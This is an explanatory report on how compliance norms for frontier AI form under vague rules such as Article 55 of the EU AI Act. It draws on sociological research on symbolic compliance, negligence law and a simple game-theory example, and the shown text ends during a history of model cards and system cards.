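# How industry norms form when AI rules leave compliance undefined

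## What does it mean for an AI rule to leave compliance undefined?

Many laws on artificial intelligence leave compliance undefined: they require companies to manage risks, test their models or document them, but do not specify which actions or results would satisfy the requirement. Companies still have to act, and what the first few do tends to become an emergent norm, a practice that companies expect of one another and outsiders expect of them, though no binding text specifies it. Most of these norms in AI began with frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

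Article 55 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act is a good example of a rule that leaves compliance undefined. It has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind familiar chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. Systemic risk is roughly the risk that the most capable of these models will damage public health, security or society on a large scale. A provider must evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It must also attack the model to find weaknesses, and document the attempt.

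A developer that sincerely wants to comply cannot tell from Article 55 of the EU AI Act whether it must test its model for help with building biological weapons, breaking into computer networks, or both. The article also does not specify whether ten attempts are enough or ten thousand are needed, whether the developer's own staff may run the tests, or how much help towards a pathogen a model can give a novice and still be released. The neighbouring duties to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and keep an "adequate" level of cybersecurity are no more definite.

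The phrase "state of the art" refers to what the best-informed people in the field are doing at the time. In frontier AI, many of those people work for the companies that Article 55 regulates. What the duty requires therefore depends partly on what those companies do. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this circularity in other fields of law and called it legal endogeneity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, uses the same standard. It bans systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, but a provider whose system was not meant for that purpose can avoid the ban by having "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The regulation lists examples, including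 refusal training and output filters, but does not set a maximum failure rate.

### Four ways to regulate a boiler

Not every rule leaves compliance undefined. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether the government steps in when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results come out. A steam boiler, which can burst if the pressure inside exceeds what its shell can bear, shows the difference.

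A prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, governs the acting stage. It might specify the thickness of a boiler's steel and the type of safety valve. A performance-based rule governs the result. The boiler must hold, say, one and a half times its working pressure without leaking, but the maker may build it any way it likes. A management-based rule governs planning. The owner must work out how the boiler could fail, write a plan for inspecting and maintaining it, train the operators and keep records. Lawyers also speak of principle-based rules, which fall outside Coglianese and Lazer's scheme. Such a rule would require only that the owner keep the boiler reasonably safe.

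An inspector can check the first rule with a gauge and the second with a pump. Under the third, management-based rule, the inspector can see whether a plan exists and whether the operators follow it, but whether the plan is good is a matter of judgement, and Coglianese and Lazer themselves note how ambiguous "good management" is. Under the fourth, principle-based rule, there may be nothing definite to check until after an explosion, when a judge has to decide what reasonable care would have been. Both of these last two kinds leave most to the firm, but only the management-based rule dictates a process.

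Article 55 combines these two. The duties to assess, mitigate, document and report are management-based, while "state of the art" and "adequate" are principles.

Such a rule can be a reasonable choice. In Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, the choice depends on how easily the government can measure the outcome it cares about, and how much the regulated firms differ from one another and change over time. A prescriptive rule can work when firms use similar and stable technology. When outcomes are easy to measure, a performance rule usually costs less for the same result. Management-based regulation has the strongest case when neither condition holds. Frontier AI seems to fit this last case, because its methods change every few months and nobody can directly measure the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe.

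Regulators, though, have much less to test a frontier AI developer's plan against than they had in the cases from which Coglianese and Lazer drew their argument. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points at which food could become contaminated, and to set their own limits and checks at each. But inspectors could also take samples to test, and a plant that shipped contaminated meat could be in violation however good its plan looked. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of that test. Coglianese and Lazer warned that where a regulator cannot make firms take the public goal seriously, the firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that advance it.

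### Why legislators leave the gap

The reason legislators give most often for leaving compliance undefined is that the technology changes quickly, and it is a fair one. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the public release of ChatGPT. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found in *Regulating AI Agents* that even the general concepts in the finished Act, such as accuracy and robustness, are a poor fit for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Specific tests written in 2021 would have aged worse than these concepts.

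Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, defend a degree of vagueness as useful. They argue that an AI rule passes through three levels: the legislature states a general duty, standards and other regulatory texts relate it to particular technologies, and engineers turn those texts into software requirements and tests. People at each level can learn from the levels below, but only if nobody has settled the rule's meaning too early. They also acknowledge that surveys find companies hesitant to invest and unevenly prepared because they cannot tell what the law requires. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but it depends on people at the lower levels passing on what they learn, and a company that has found a cheap way to comply has little reason to do so.

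The same problem affects the argument that it is efficient to let developers choose the methods because they know their models better than any ministry does. Coglianese and Lazer also start from the assumption that firms know more, but they add that firms have no natural motive to share what they know or to bear the cost of serving the public goal. If developers write easy tests, outsiders will find it hard to notice because they know less about the models.

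Political compromise is harder to document, because negotiators seldom record that they chose a vague word to stop arguing. But general wording lets people who disagree about the details vote for the same text, and the history of the AI Act is at least consistent with this. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and that detailed guidance on compliance came in a separate, voluntary code of practice.

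### The official means of filling it

EU legislators intended to close the gap mainly through harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity". According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, this means the authorities must prove that the product breaks the law, whereas the company would otherwise have to prove that it complies. The presumption takes effect only after the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

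Codes of practice are weaker than harmonised standards. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, but a code carries no presumption of conformity. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so compliance again depends on the word "adequate". The Commission's guidelines and templates rank below the codes. These texts, including the codes, can themselves need explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a study of how providers should interpret a single commitment in the code for general-purpose models, the one on who inside the company is responsible for risk. It includes a detailed checklist.

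The standards for high-risk AI systems came too late. The Act's high-risk category covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then a second one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. The briefing gives the second deadline as August 2025, while the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the drafting committee, gives it as August 2026, and most of the standards missed both.

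The committee's explanation was that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus among people from more than 20 countries takes time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted an "exceptional and temporary" fast track. A draft approved at the public comment stage can now skip the formal vote, and the drafters deal with any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves time but weakens the consensus that gives standards much of their authority. The process has also been criticized for its secrecy. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published that November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness.

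The first standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026 and gained harmonised status in October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It is management-based in Coglianese and Lazer's terms, so a company that follows it still makes many substantive choices itself. The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft open for comment in May 2026, and in October the Parliament's researchers listed every standard except the first as under development.

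Legislators responded by delaying the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They gave the late standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

Frontier developers got no such postponement. Article 55 already applies to them, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. The article refers to "standardised protocols", but as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked any European standards body to write a standard for general-purpose models. The legislators therefore treated missing standards as a reason to suspend one set of duties but let another, arguably vaguer set go ahead without them.

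In the meantime, developers work out what compliance means, along with the outside evaluators they hire, the auditors who review their claims and, eventually, the courts. Officials then borrow from the resulting norms, as they did in the EU's Code of Practice and in California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI. Regulators also begin enforcement by asking companies what they do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about recent safety incidents, including how each had changed its risk assessment and security practices in response.

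### Rigour, the minimum, and how to tell them apart

A norm that forms this way can tighten over time, as companies copy the most careful among them and outsiders come to expect more, until once-exceptional practice becomes the minimum for a respectable firm. It can also settle at the cheapest version that regulators, customers and courts will accept, and stay there while the models grow more capable. A duty tied to the state of the art allows either outcome. The legal standard rises if leading developers test more thoroughly, but if they all drop an expensive test, it becomes difficult to argue that the law requires it.

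Five signs help to show which is happening.

1. Specificity of the text. "We test for dangerous capabilities" commits a company to very little. A policy that names the test, the number of attempts and the score that would stop a release gives an outsider something to hold it to.

2. Strength of obligation. The verb matters here. The AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the Digital Omnibus they need only "take measures to support" its development, and need not guarantee any particular level. If binding law can soften like this, a voluntary policy can do so more easily.

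3. Outside verification. Somebody other than the company should be able to check the claim. Uuk's newsletter also covers an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who complain that the most demanding duties on frontier developers rest on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results and computing use for itself.

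4. Breadth of adoption. A norm that one company follows is a house rule. Breadth is the easiest sign to count and also the easiest to misread, since a practice may spread precisely because it has become undemanding.

5. Actual conduct. A firm can publish an exacting policy and not follow it. Some laws even permit this: under the Massachusetts Toxic Use Reduction Act, as Coglianese and Lazer describe it, firms must draw up a plan to use fewer toxic chemicals but need not carry it out.

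The signs can move in opposite directions. For example, a norm may gain adherents in the same year that its wording softens. Conduct matters most, because the other four signs are valuable mainly for their effect on it, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to observe. So much of the evidence on AI norms concerns documents, and a stricter document is only indirect evidence of a safer model.

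## Why do companies converge on the same practice without being told to?

Firms that face the same vague duty often end up with similar offices, policies and documents, even though they could respond in many ways. Sociologists studied this pattern for decades before anyone regulated AI. Much of the best evidence comes from American employment law, because Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964 and left employers to decide what that meant for hiring, promotion and complaints.

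### Pressure, imitation and shared training

The usual starting point is *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. They argued that organisations were now becoming alike mainly because of pressure from governments and the professions, a process they called institutional isomorphism (sameness of form). In their account, managers who each acted rationally to change their own organisation paradoxically made all of them more alike. An older view held that market competition drove organisations to adopt the same efficient bureaucratic structure.

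DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures, of which coercion is the most obvious. It comes from bodies an organisation depends on, such as a government, a parent company or a dominant customer, and need not be a legal order. If a ministry that buys AI services asks every bidder for a safety policy, every bidder will write one. DiMaggio and Powell linked this pressure to dependence on a few central sources of money and other resources.

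Companies imitate each other most when they are unsure what to aim for or how their technology works. Copying a respected rival saves the work of finding an answer and is easy to defend to a board. For example, an AI company that has never tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons could adapt a competitor's frontier safety framework, a published policy on how a developer will assess and limit severe risks. Shared professions also push companies toward the same practice. Lawyers, engineers and safety researchers who took similar courses and move between the same employers bring the same idea of how a competent firm behaves.

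These pressures are hard to separate in practice. A company may copy a rival's policy because a lawyer it hired from that rival thinks a regulator will like it. None of the three pressures depends on the practice doing any good. The theory predicts that firms will become alike, but not whether they will settle on a high standard or a low one.

### How a vague law acquires a meaning

Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity also explains how the shared practice can become the legal standard. She developed it over more than 25 years and set it out in full in *Working Law* (2016), whose chapters roughly follow the stages of the process. The spread of internal grievance procedures for harassment shows how the stages fit together.

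Convergence begins with an ambiguous law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination, so employers could not look up which promotion system would satisfy it. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), Edelman found that an ambiguous law leaves employers the most discretion when it also regulates their procedures and provides only weak enforcement.

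Professionals then tell employers how much legal risk they face. Personnel managers, diversity consultants and employment lawyers knew more about the Act than executives did, and they stood to gain from new departments and contracts. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, his 2018 review of Edelman's book, the sociologist Frank Dobbin recounts how these specialists exaggerated the legal risk so that firms would buy compliance measures.

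Anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures spread from firm to firm. Edelman called these symbolic structures because they show that an organisation is paying attention to the law. Symbolic compliance means adopting them to signal obedience, whether or not they achieve the law's purpose. For example, some employers gave their new equal opportunity officers no real authority to change how managers hired or promoted.

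Inside the firm, managers reinterpret the law to suit the business. Edelman called this stage the managerialization of law. Training courses on "diversity" came to cover differences in dress style as well as race, and some managers treated racism as a clash of personalities. A company could treat a worker's complaint of discrimination as a communication problem.

In the last stage, courts accept the practice that companies have adopted. Employers' lawyers repeatedly cited grievance procedures as a defence in harassment cases. Judges at first mentioned the procedures occasionally, then began to call them relevant, and in two 1998 rulings the Supreme Court approved them as part of a defence. An employer without a procedure was now at a disadvantage in court, although Congress had never required one. Many disputes never reached a judge because, as Dobbin notes, employees' own lawyers advised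 them to drop a case when the employer could show it had a diversity programme.

Edelman tested the early stages with event-history analysis, which follows organisations year by year to estimate what makes them more likely to adopt a practice. Her first such study, *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), covered 52 organisations. She found that the civil rights laws of the 1960s had made arbitrary treatment of staff look illegitimate, even where the laws did not directly regulate it, and that employers responded by giving workers more formal rights.

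Her 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, used a nationwide survey of 346 organisations to model when they created equal opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules. Organisations with closer ties to government tended to create them earlier. Once a form of compliance had survived or avoided legal challenge, other organisations were likely to adopt it.

In 1999 Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger found that personnel professionals promoted grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits, regardless of whether the procedures reduced discrimination. The three researchers called the belief in this protection a "rational myth". The belief could become true, because some courts began to accept a procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, though other courts still held the employer liable.

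Separate research supports the link between vague law and uniform practice. In *Equal Opportunity Law and the Construction of Internal Labor Markets*, Dobbin, Sutton and colleagues (1993) studied 279 organisations and attributed the spread of formal promotion systems to equal opportunity law rather than to efficiency, the explanation economists had given. In *The Strength of a Weak State* (1998), Dobbin and Sutton found that the law had also led employers to create departments for personnel, safety and benefits. Over time, middle managers stopped mentioning the law and defended the departments as good business. A practice justified this way can outlast the legal threat that produced it, which makes it hard to tell later why a firm adopted it.

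### How often judges defer

Edelman's group tested the theory's claim about courts on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found that judges became increasingly likely to infer from the mere presence of a policy or procedure that an employer had not discriminated. In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same sample to examine which side won.

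Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded how the judge had treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure. They counted deference if the judge relied on one without asking whether it was adequate, called it adequate despite strong evidence in the opinion that it was not, or admitted that it was defective and relied on it anyway. In one case, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, the employer's policy did not protect a woman from retaliation and told her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused. The court acknowledged these problems but ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do". The students did not count deference if a judge made even a minimal check of whether a policy worked, so the figures are probably low.

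Judges in the district courts, which hear cases first, deferred in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. The researchers found no deference in the appeal courts before 1980, but judges there deferred in almost 30 per cent of opinions by the mid-1990s.

The coefficients that Krieger and colleagues report imply that each structure a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two thirds. When a judge examined a structure and found it adequate, the odds fell by about 70 per cent. Deferring to a structure without examining it therefore helped the employer nearly as much as examining and approving it, and judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they approved.

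This does not prove that deference decided the cases, because a judge may settle on a ruling first and mention the policy afterwards to justify it. Krieger and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found the same association when they compared opinions by the same judge. It also held among requests to end a case without trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. The association was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. These checks make it less likely that pro-employer judges were just looking for an excuse. They do less to rule out the possibility that judges saw no need to examine the employer's policy when the employee's claim was plainly weak. The evidence that deference grew is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much it affected rulings.

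Judges deferred most when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal question concerned something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent. The second finding should worry anyone who relies on courts to judge AI safety, because outsiders also can't easily see how well a developer manages risk.

### Where the theory should apply

*Let's Talk* (2019), an essay on what Edelman's book means for financial regulation, identifies three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: the law is ambiguous, there is no clear measure of whether it is achieving its purpose, and intermediaries such as lawyers and consultants stand between the law and the people who must follow it. It argues that all three are especially prominent in finance.

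Article 55 of the EU AI Act seems to meet the first two conditions, because its duties are undefined and its aim is hard to measure. It meets the third because developers rely on lawyers and outside evaluators to interpret it. But it is enforced differently from American employment law, which depends largely on individual workers suing, often against opponents with far more money. Judges in those cases respond to what the two sides bring them, whereas the European Commission can question a developer on its own initiative and keep asking. That gives the Commission a better chance than a judge of finding out whether a developer does what its policy document says, provided it has staff who can assess the answers.

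### When symbolic structures change results

Under Edelman's definition, an office or policy that began as a signal may still do some good, though this point is a common objection to her. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), another essay on her book, raises the question of when such structures might be effective.

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) provides much of the answer. It covers 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. American employers above a certain size must report each year how many people of each race and sex they employ in each broad type of job. Kalev and colleagues combined these reports with a survey of when workplaces had adopted each of seven diversity measures. They then estimated how the make-up of management changed after adoption, controlling for fixed differences between workplaces, national trends and many other influences.

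The table gives the estimated change in each group's share of managers, relative to its share when the workplace adopted the measure. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 1 per cent level.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +13.9%* | +29.8%* | +10.0%* |
| Full-time diversity staff | +8.9%* | +14.3%* | +14.3%* |
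| Affirmative action plan | +7.6%* | 0% | +4.2%* |
| Mentoring | −0.5% | +23.5%* | +4.8% |
| Networking programmes | +6.7%* | 0% | −10.0%* |
| Rating managers on diversity | +5.0% | 0% | −8.3%* |
| Diversity training | 0% | −5.9%* | +4.5% |

Committees, dedicated staff and affirmative action plans did best overall. In each, a particular person or group is responsible for progress and checks it regularly. Training and ratings, which aim to change how individual managers think and behave, did little or backfired. Some of the large percentage changes are relative to small starting figures, though. For example, a diversity committee raised black women's share of managers from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent.

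The weaker measures also worked better with support. Training did more for white women at workplaces that had made someone responsible for diversity. Among federal contractors, which the government required to have affirmative action plans, gains for white women and black men followed training. Gains also followed government compliance reviews and discrimination lawsuits.

Employers did not adopt these measures at random, so a firm that was already changing might also have set up a committee. Kalev and colleagues got similar results when they compared only firms that eventually adopted a given measure, which makes this explanation less likely. Their data do not show whether anyone reached the executive ranks, because the official reports put nearly all managers in one category.

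*Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work?* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2018) describes how diversity training spread even though hundreds of studies since the 1930s had suggested that anti-bias training does not change behaviour or workplaces. Trainers began to make a business case for diversity training in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration was trying to dismantle affirmative action rules. By 2005, 65 per cent of large firms offered it. Company lawyers recommended it as protection against lawsuits.

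Edelman's theory seems right about why such measures spread, but not all of them are empty. By analogy, a safety policy at an AI company is probably worth more if a named person has the authority to carry it out and must report on the results. An important weakness of this analogy is that frontier AI has no equivalent of the yearly count of managers that employers had to make, which let Kalev and colleagues separate the useful measures from the useless ones. Without one, an AI developer could keep an ineffective practice for years and nobody could show that it didn't work.

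### When a whole industry is careless

In negligence cases, where someone seeks compensation for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, judges are formally not supposed to let an industry set its own standard. The leading American opinion on this is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Judge Learned Hand wrote for a federal appeals court in New York.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were each towing three coal barges up the coast from Virginia towards New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, but a gale blew up the next day and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast warnings by radio, but the only radios on the tugs belonged to their masters and were not working. The owners of the lost barges and cargo argued that the tug company should have supplied working radios.

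The tug company could reply that tugs did not generally carry radios, since only one line supplied them. Hand rejected this defense. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, that courts must in the end decide what care requires, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The court held the tugs liable, along with the barges, because the barges had leaked and their pumps had failed.

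Lawyers often quote those lines, but the case was easier than the lines suggest. Hand pointed out that some tugs had radios and others did not, so there was no settled custom against them. He reasoned that when some have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. The court therefore sided with the more careful part of a divided industry and did not need to condemn a practice that everybody followed.

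Hand also remarked that courts seldom have such good evidence of what impartial experts think, confirmed by what they did at the time. Four other tows had taken shelter that day after hearing a milder forecast than the one the two tugs missed, and the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have done the same if he had heard it. A suitable radio was also cheap and fairly reliable.

A defendant in a negligence case gains a good deal by matching its peers. Judge Learned Hand accepted that "in most cases reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence". If no company takes a precaution, a claimant has no careful competitor to point to and must persuade the court that the precaution was available, affordable and likely to have prevented the harm. An AI developer that tests at least as much as its rivals is therefore in a stronger position, although it could still lose. If one rival tests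 much more, a claimant can point to that rival to argue that the developer should have done more.

### An illustrative example with three firms

A company's best choice may therefore depend on what its rivals choose. In an example with invented figures, three identical AI developers each choose between minimal testing, which costs $2 million a year, and rigorous testing, which costs $10 million. A firm that tests minimally also expects to lose $6 million, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, for each rival that tests rigorously. If no rival does, it expects no such loss, because outsiders have no better firm to compare it with.

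| Rivals that test rigorously | Cost of minimal testing | Cost of rigorous testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | $10 million | Minimal |
| 1 | $8 million | $10 million | Minimal |
| 2 | $14 million | $10 million | Rigorous |

If all three firms test rigorously, each pays $10 million, and any firm that cut back alone would pay $14 million, so none does. If all three test minimally, each pays $2 million, and any firm that improved alone would pay $10 million, so again none changes. Economists call each of these stable outcomes a Nash equilibrium, because no firm can save money by changing its choice alone. With the same costs and penalties, the firms can therefore stay at either standard, depending on where they began.

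The firms prefer the minimal outcome, which saves each of them $8 million. The table leaves out the harm that weak testing might do to everyone else.

The general condition is short. Let *c* be the extra cost of rigorous testing, *p* the penalty per rigorous rival, *k* the number of rigorous rivals, and *L* a basic penalty that a firm expects for minimal testing even if every firm does the same. A firm chooses rigour when

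*L* + *pk* > *c*.

With three firms, both outcomes are stable when *L* < *c* < *L* + 2*p*. In the table, *L* is 0, *c* is 8 and *p* is 6, so the condition holds.

Hand's ruling raises *L*, because a court willing to find a whole industry careless makes minimal testing risky even when every firm does it. If *L* rises above $8 million, minimal testing stops being stable and all three firms improve. A smaller rise can be enough if outside pressure moves one firm first. If *L* is $3 million, three firms testing minimally would stay as they are, at a cost of $5 million each. But if a law or a large customer forced one firm to test rigorously, minimal testing would cost the other two $11 million each, so they would follow. The first firm would then gain nothing by going back, even if the outside pressure ended.

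Standards can fall in the same way. If models became harder to test and rigorous testing cost $15 million, with the other original figures unchanged, a firm with two rigorous rivals would save $1 million by cutting back and accepting the penalty. The other two would then have even less reason to continue testing rigorously. The same would happen at the original testing cost if the penalty fell below $4 million per rival, for example because customers stopped caring how a model had been tested.

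This assumes that outsiders can tell rigorous testing from minimal testing, which Edelman's research gives reason to doubt. Suppose a firm can test minimally and spend another $1 million on documents that make its testing look rigorous. If outsiders can't tell the difference, the firm pays $3 million in total and avoids the penalty. Rigorous testing is then no longer stable, because each firm could save $7 million by switching. If all three switch, none has a reason to switch back. Rigorous testing would cost a firm $10 million. Minimal testing without the documents would cost it $14 million, including the penalty, because outsiders would still believe that its two rivals were rigorous.

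An inspector who might uncover the imitation can change the result again. If a firm that is caught pays the full $12 million penalty, faking costs it an expected $3 million plus $12 million times the chance of being caught. Honest testing, at $10 million, is cheaper only if that chance is above about 58 per cent.

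## How did model cards and system cards become expected?

A model card is a short standard document stating what an AI model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails. A system card is a longer report on a major model's safety tests and safeguards, which the developer publishes at release. Neither existed before 2018. By the spring of 2025, a frontier developer that released a model without one had to explain the omission to the press, although no American or European law then in force required either document.

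The terms "model card" and "system card" overlap in practice. Strictly, a model is the trained network, while a system also includes the filters, tools and usage rules around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies use both labels for reports on their latest releases, and that model cards often discuss whole systems and vice versa. Anthropic, for instance, called its reports on Claude models "model cards" until 2025 and has since called them "system cards".

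### The first proposals

The idea draws heavily on electronics, where a component such as a capacitor comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, so engineers can choose a part without testing it first. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed an equivalent for the datasets that developers use to train and test models.

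Gebru and colleagues grouped their questions by the stages of a dataset's life. The motivation questions cover why the creators made the dataset and who funded it. The composition questions cover what each item is, how many there are, what is missing or wrong, and whether anyone could identify a person from the data. In the collection section, creators explain how they obtained the data, what they paid the workers who gathered it, and whether the people in it consented. The remaining questions cover cleaning and labelling, suitable and unsuitable uses, the terms of distribution, and who will maintain the dataset. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also opposed automating the process, because they wanted creators to reflect on their choices while they could still change them.

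*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a companion document for the trained model, one or two pages long with nine sections. Most of the paper's authors worked at Google.

| Section | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, how they trained it, its licence, and where to send questions |
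| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and environments that may affect how well it works |
| Metrics | The chosen measures of performance, any decision thresholds, and how the developer estimated variation |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them |
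| Training data | The same information where possible, or at least the distribution of the data over the relevant factors |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group, and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Use of sensitive data, foreseeable risks and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Any other concerns or advice for users |

The quantitative analyses were the most important part of the proposal. Gebru and colleagues cite a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost perfect for lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33 per cent for darker-skinned women. One overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, and separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked for results for combinations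 of groups as well as for each group.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asked for less detail about how a company had made its model. It acknowledged that training data details might be impossible to provide, and said the card should not force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. These exceptions probably made the proposal easier for companies to accept. They also cover much of what frontier developers now leave out.

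The analogy with electronics was also incomplete. Engineers can compare two capacitors because bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission specify how manufacturers should test them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that machine learning had no standard stress tests or format for reporting results. Their proposal supplied a format, but each developer would still choose its own tests.

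### How Hugging Face made the card a default

Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing AI models, made model cards a routine part of uploading a model. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes how the site adopted the proposal and displays each model's README, the introductory file programmers usually include with their code, under the label "Model Card". A developer who uploads any introductory text therefore has a model card, whatever the text covers. Hugging Face also offers guidelines and a writing tool, and some of its training software fills in parts of the card automatically. Mitchell joined the company in 2021, an example of how a practice can move between employers with the professionals who believe in it.

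In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022, or about 43 per cent, had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
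| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained their models and left out how well the models worked and where they failed. Training sections were also becoming more common, while most other sections were becoming rarer. Even developers who did report an evaluation tended to give one score for the whole test set, the practice Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to end.

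Environmental impact sections were an exception to the decline, but developers had not written most of them. In 542 of the 639 cards that had one, the text matched a template from automated model-building tools. A default can evidently fill in a section with little effort, at least when software can measure the answer, but it can't provide an assessment of who might misuse a model or which groups to test it on.

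Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether a better card attracts users. They took 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card of about 600 words for each. They left 92 similar models alone and compared the two groups' weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after the cards were added. To estimate the effect, they subtracted the change among the models left alone from the change among those with new cards, which removes any trend that affects both groups.

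The results differed between the two batches. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10.6 to 47.5 per cent, while the comparison group did not change significantly. The first batch showed no detectable effect, as downloads of its 26 models rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak, because they uploaded the batches only a week apart and the holiday fell within three weeks of both. The experiment leaves it uncertain whether documentation increases downloads.

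Each descriptive card took about 40 minutes to write, so lack of time can't explain why so many developers left sections empty. A real evaluation takes far more work, since somebody has to run the tests first.

A smaller, later sample suggests the same imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 cards from Hugging Face. Over 90 per cent included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but fewer than 20 per cent gave any detail on interpretability, meaning how a person could understand why the model produces a given output. The high figure for evaluation metrics may reflect a different choice of models and method of counting, so it is not good evidence that cards had improved since 2022.

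### System cards and the disputes of 2025

OpenAI at first followed the short format, publishing brief model cards for GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. In April 2022 it used the name "system card" for a report on DALL·E 2, an image generator, and in March 2023 it released a system card of about 60 pages with GPT-4. The GPT-4 card described how outside experts had tried to get dangerous help from the model, what early versions had produced, and what OpenAI had changed before release. Although OpenAI now documented risks in much more detail, it disclosed much less than before about how it built the model. The accompanying technical report gave no details of GPT-4's size, training data or computing power, and OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

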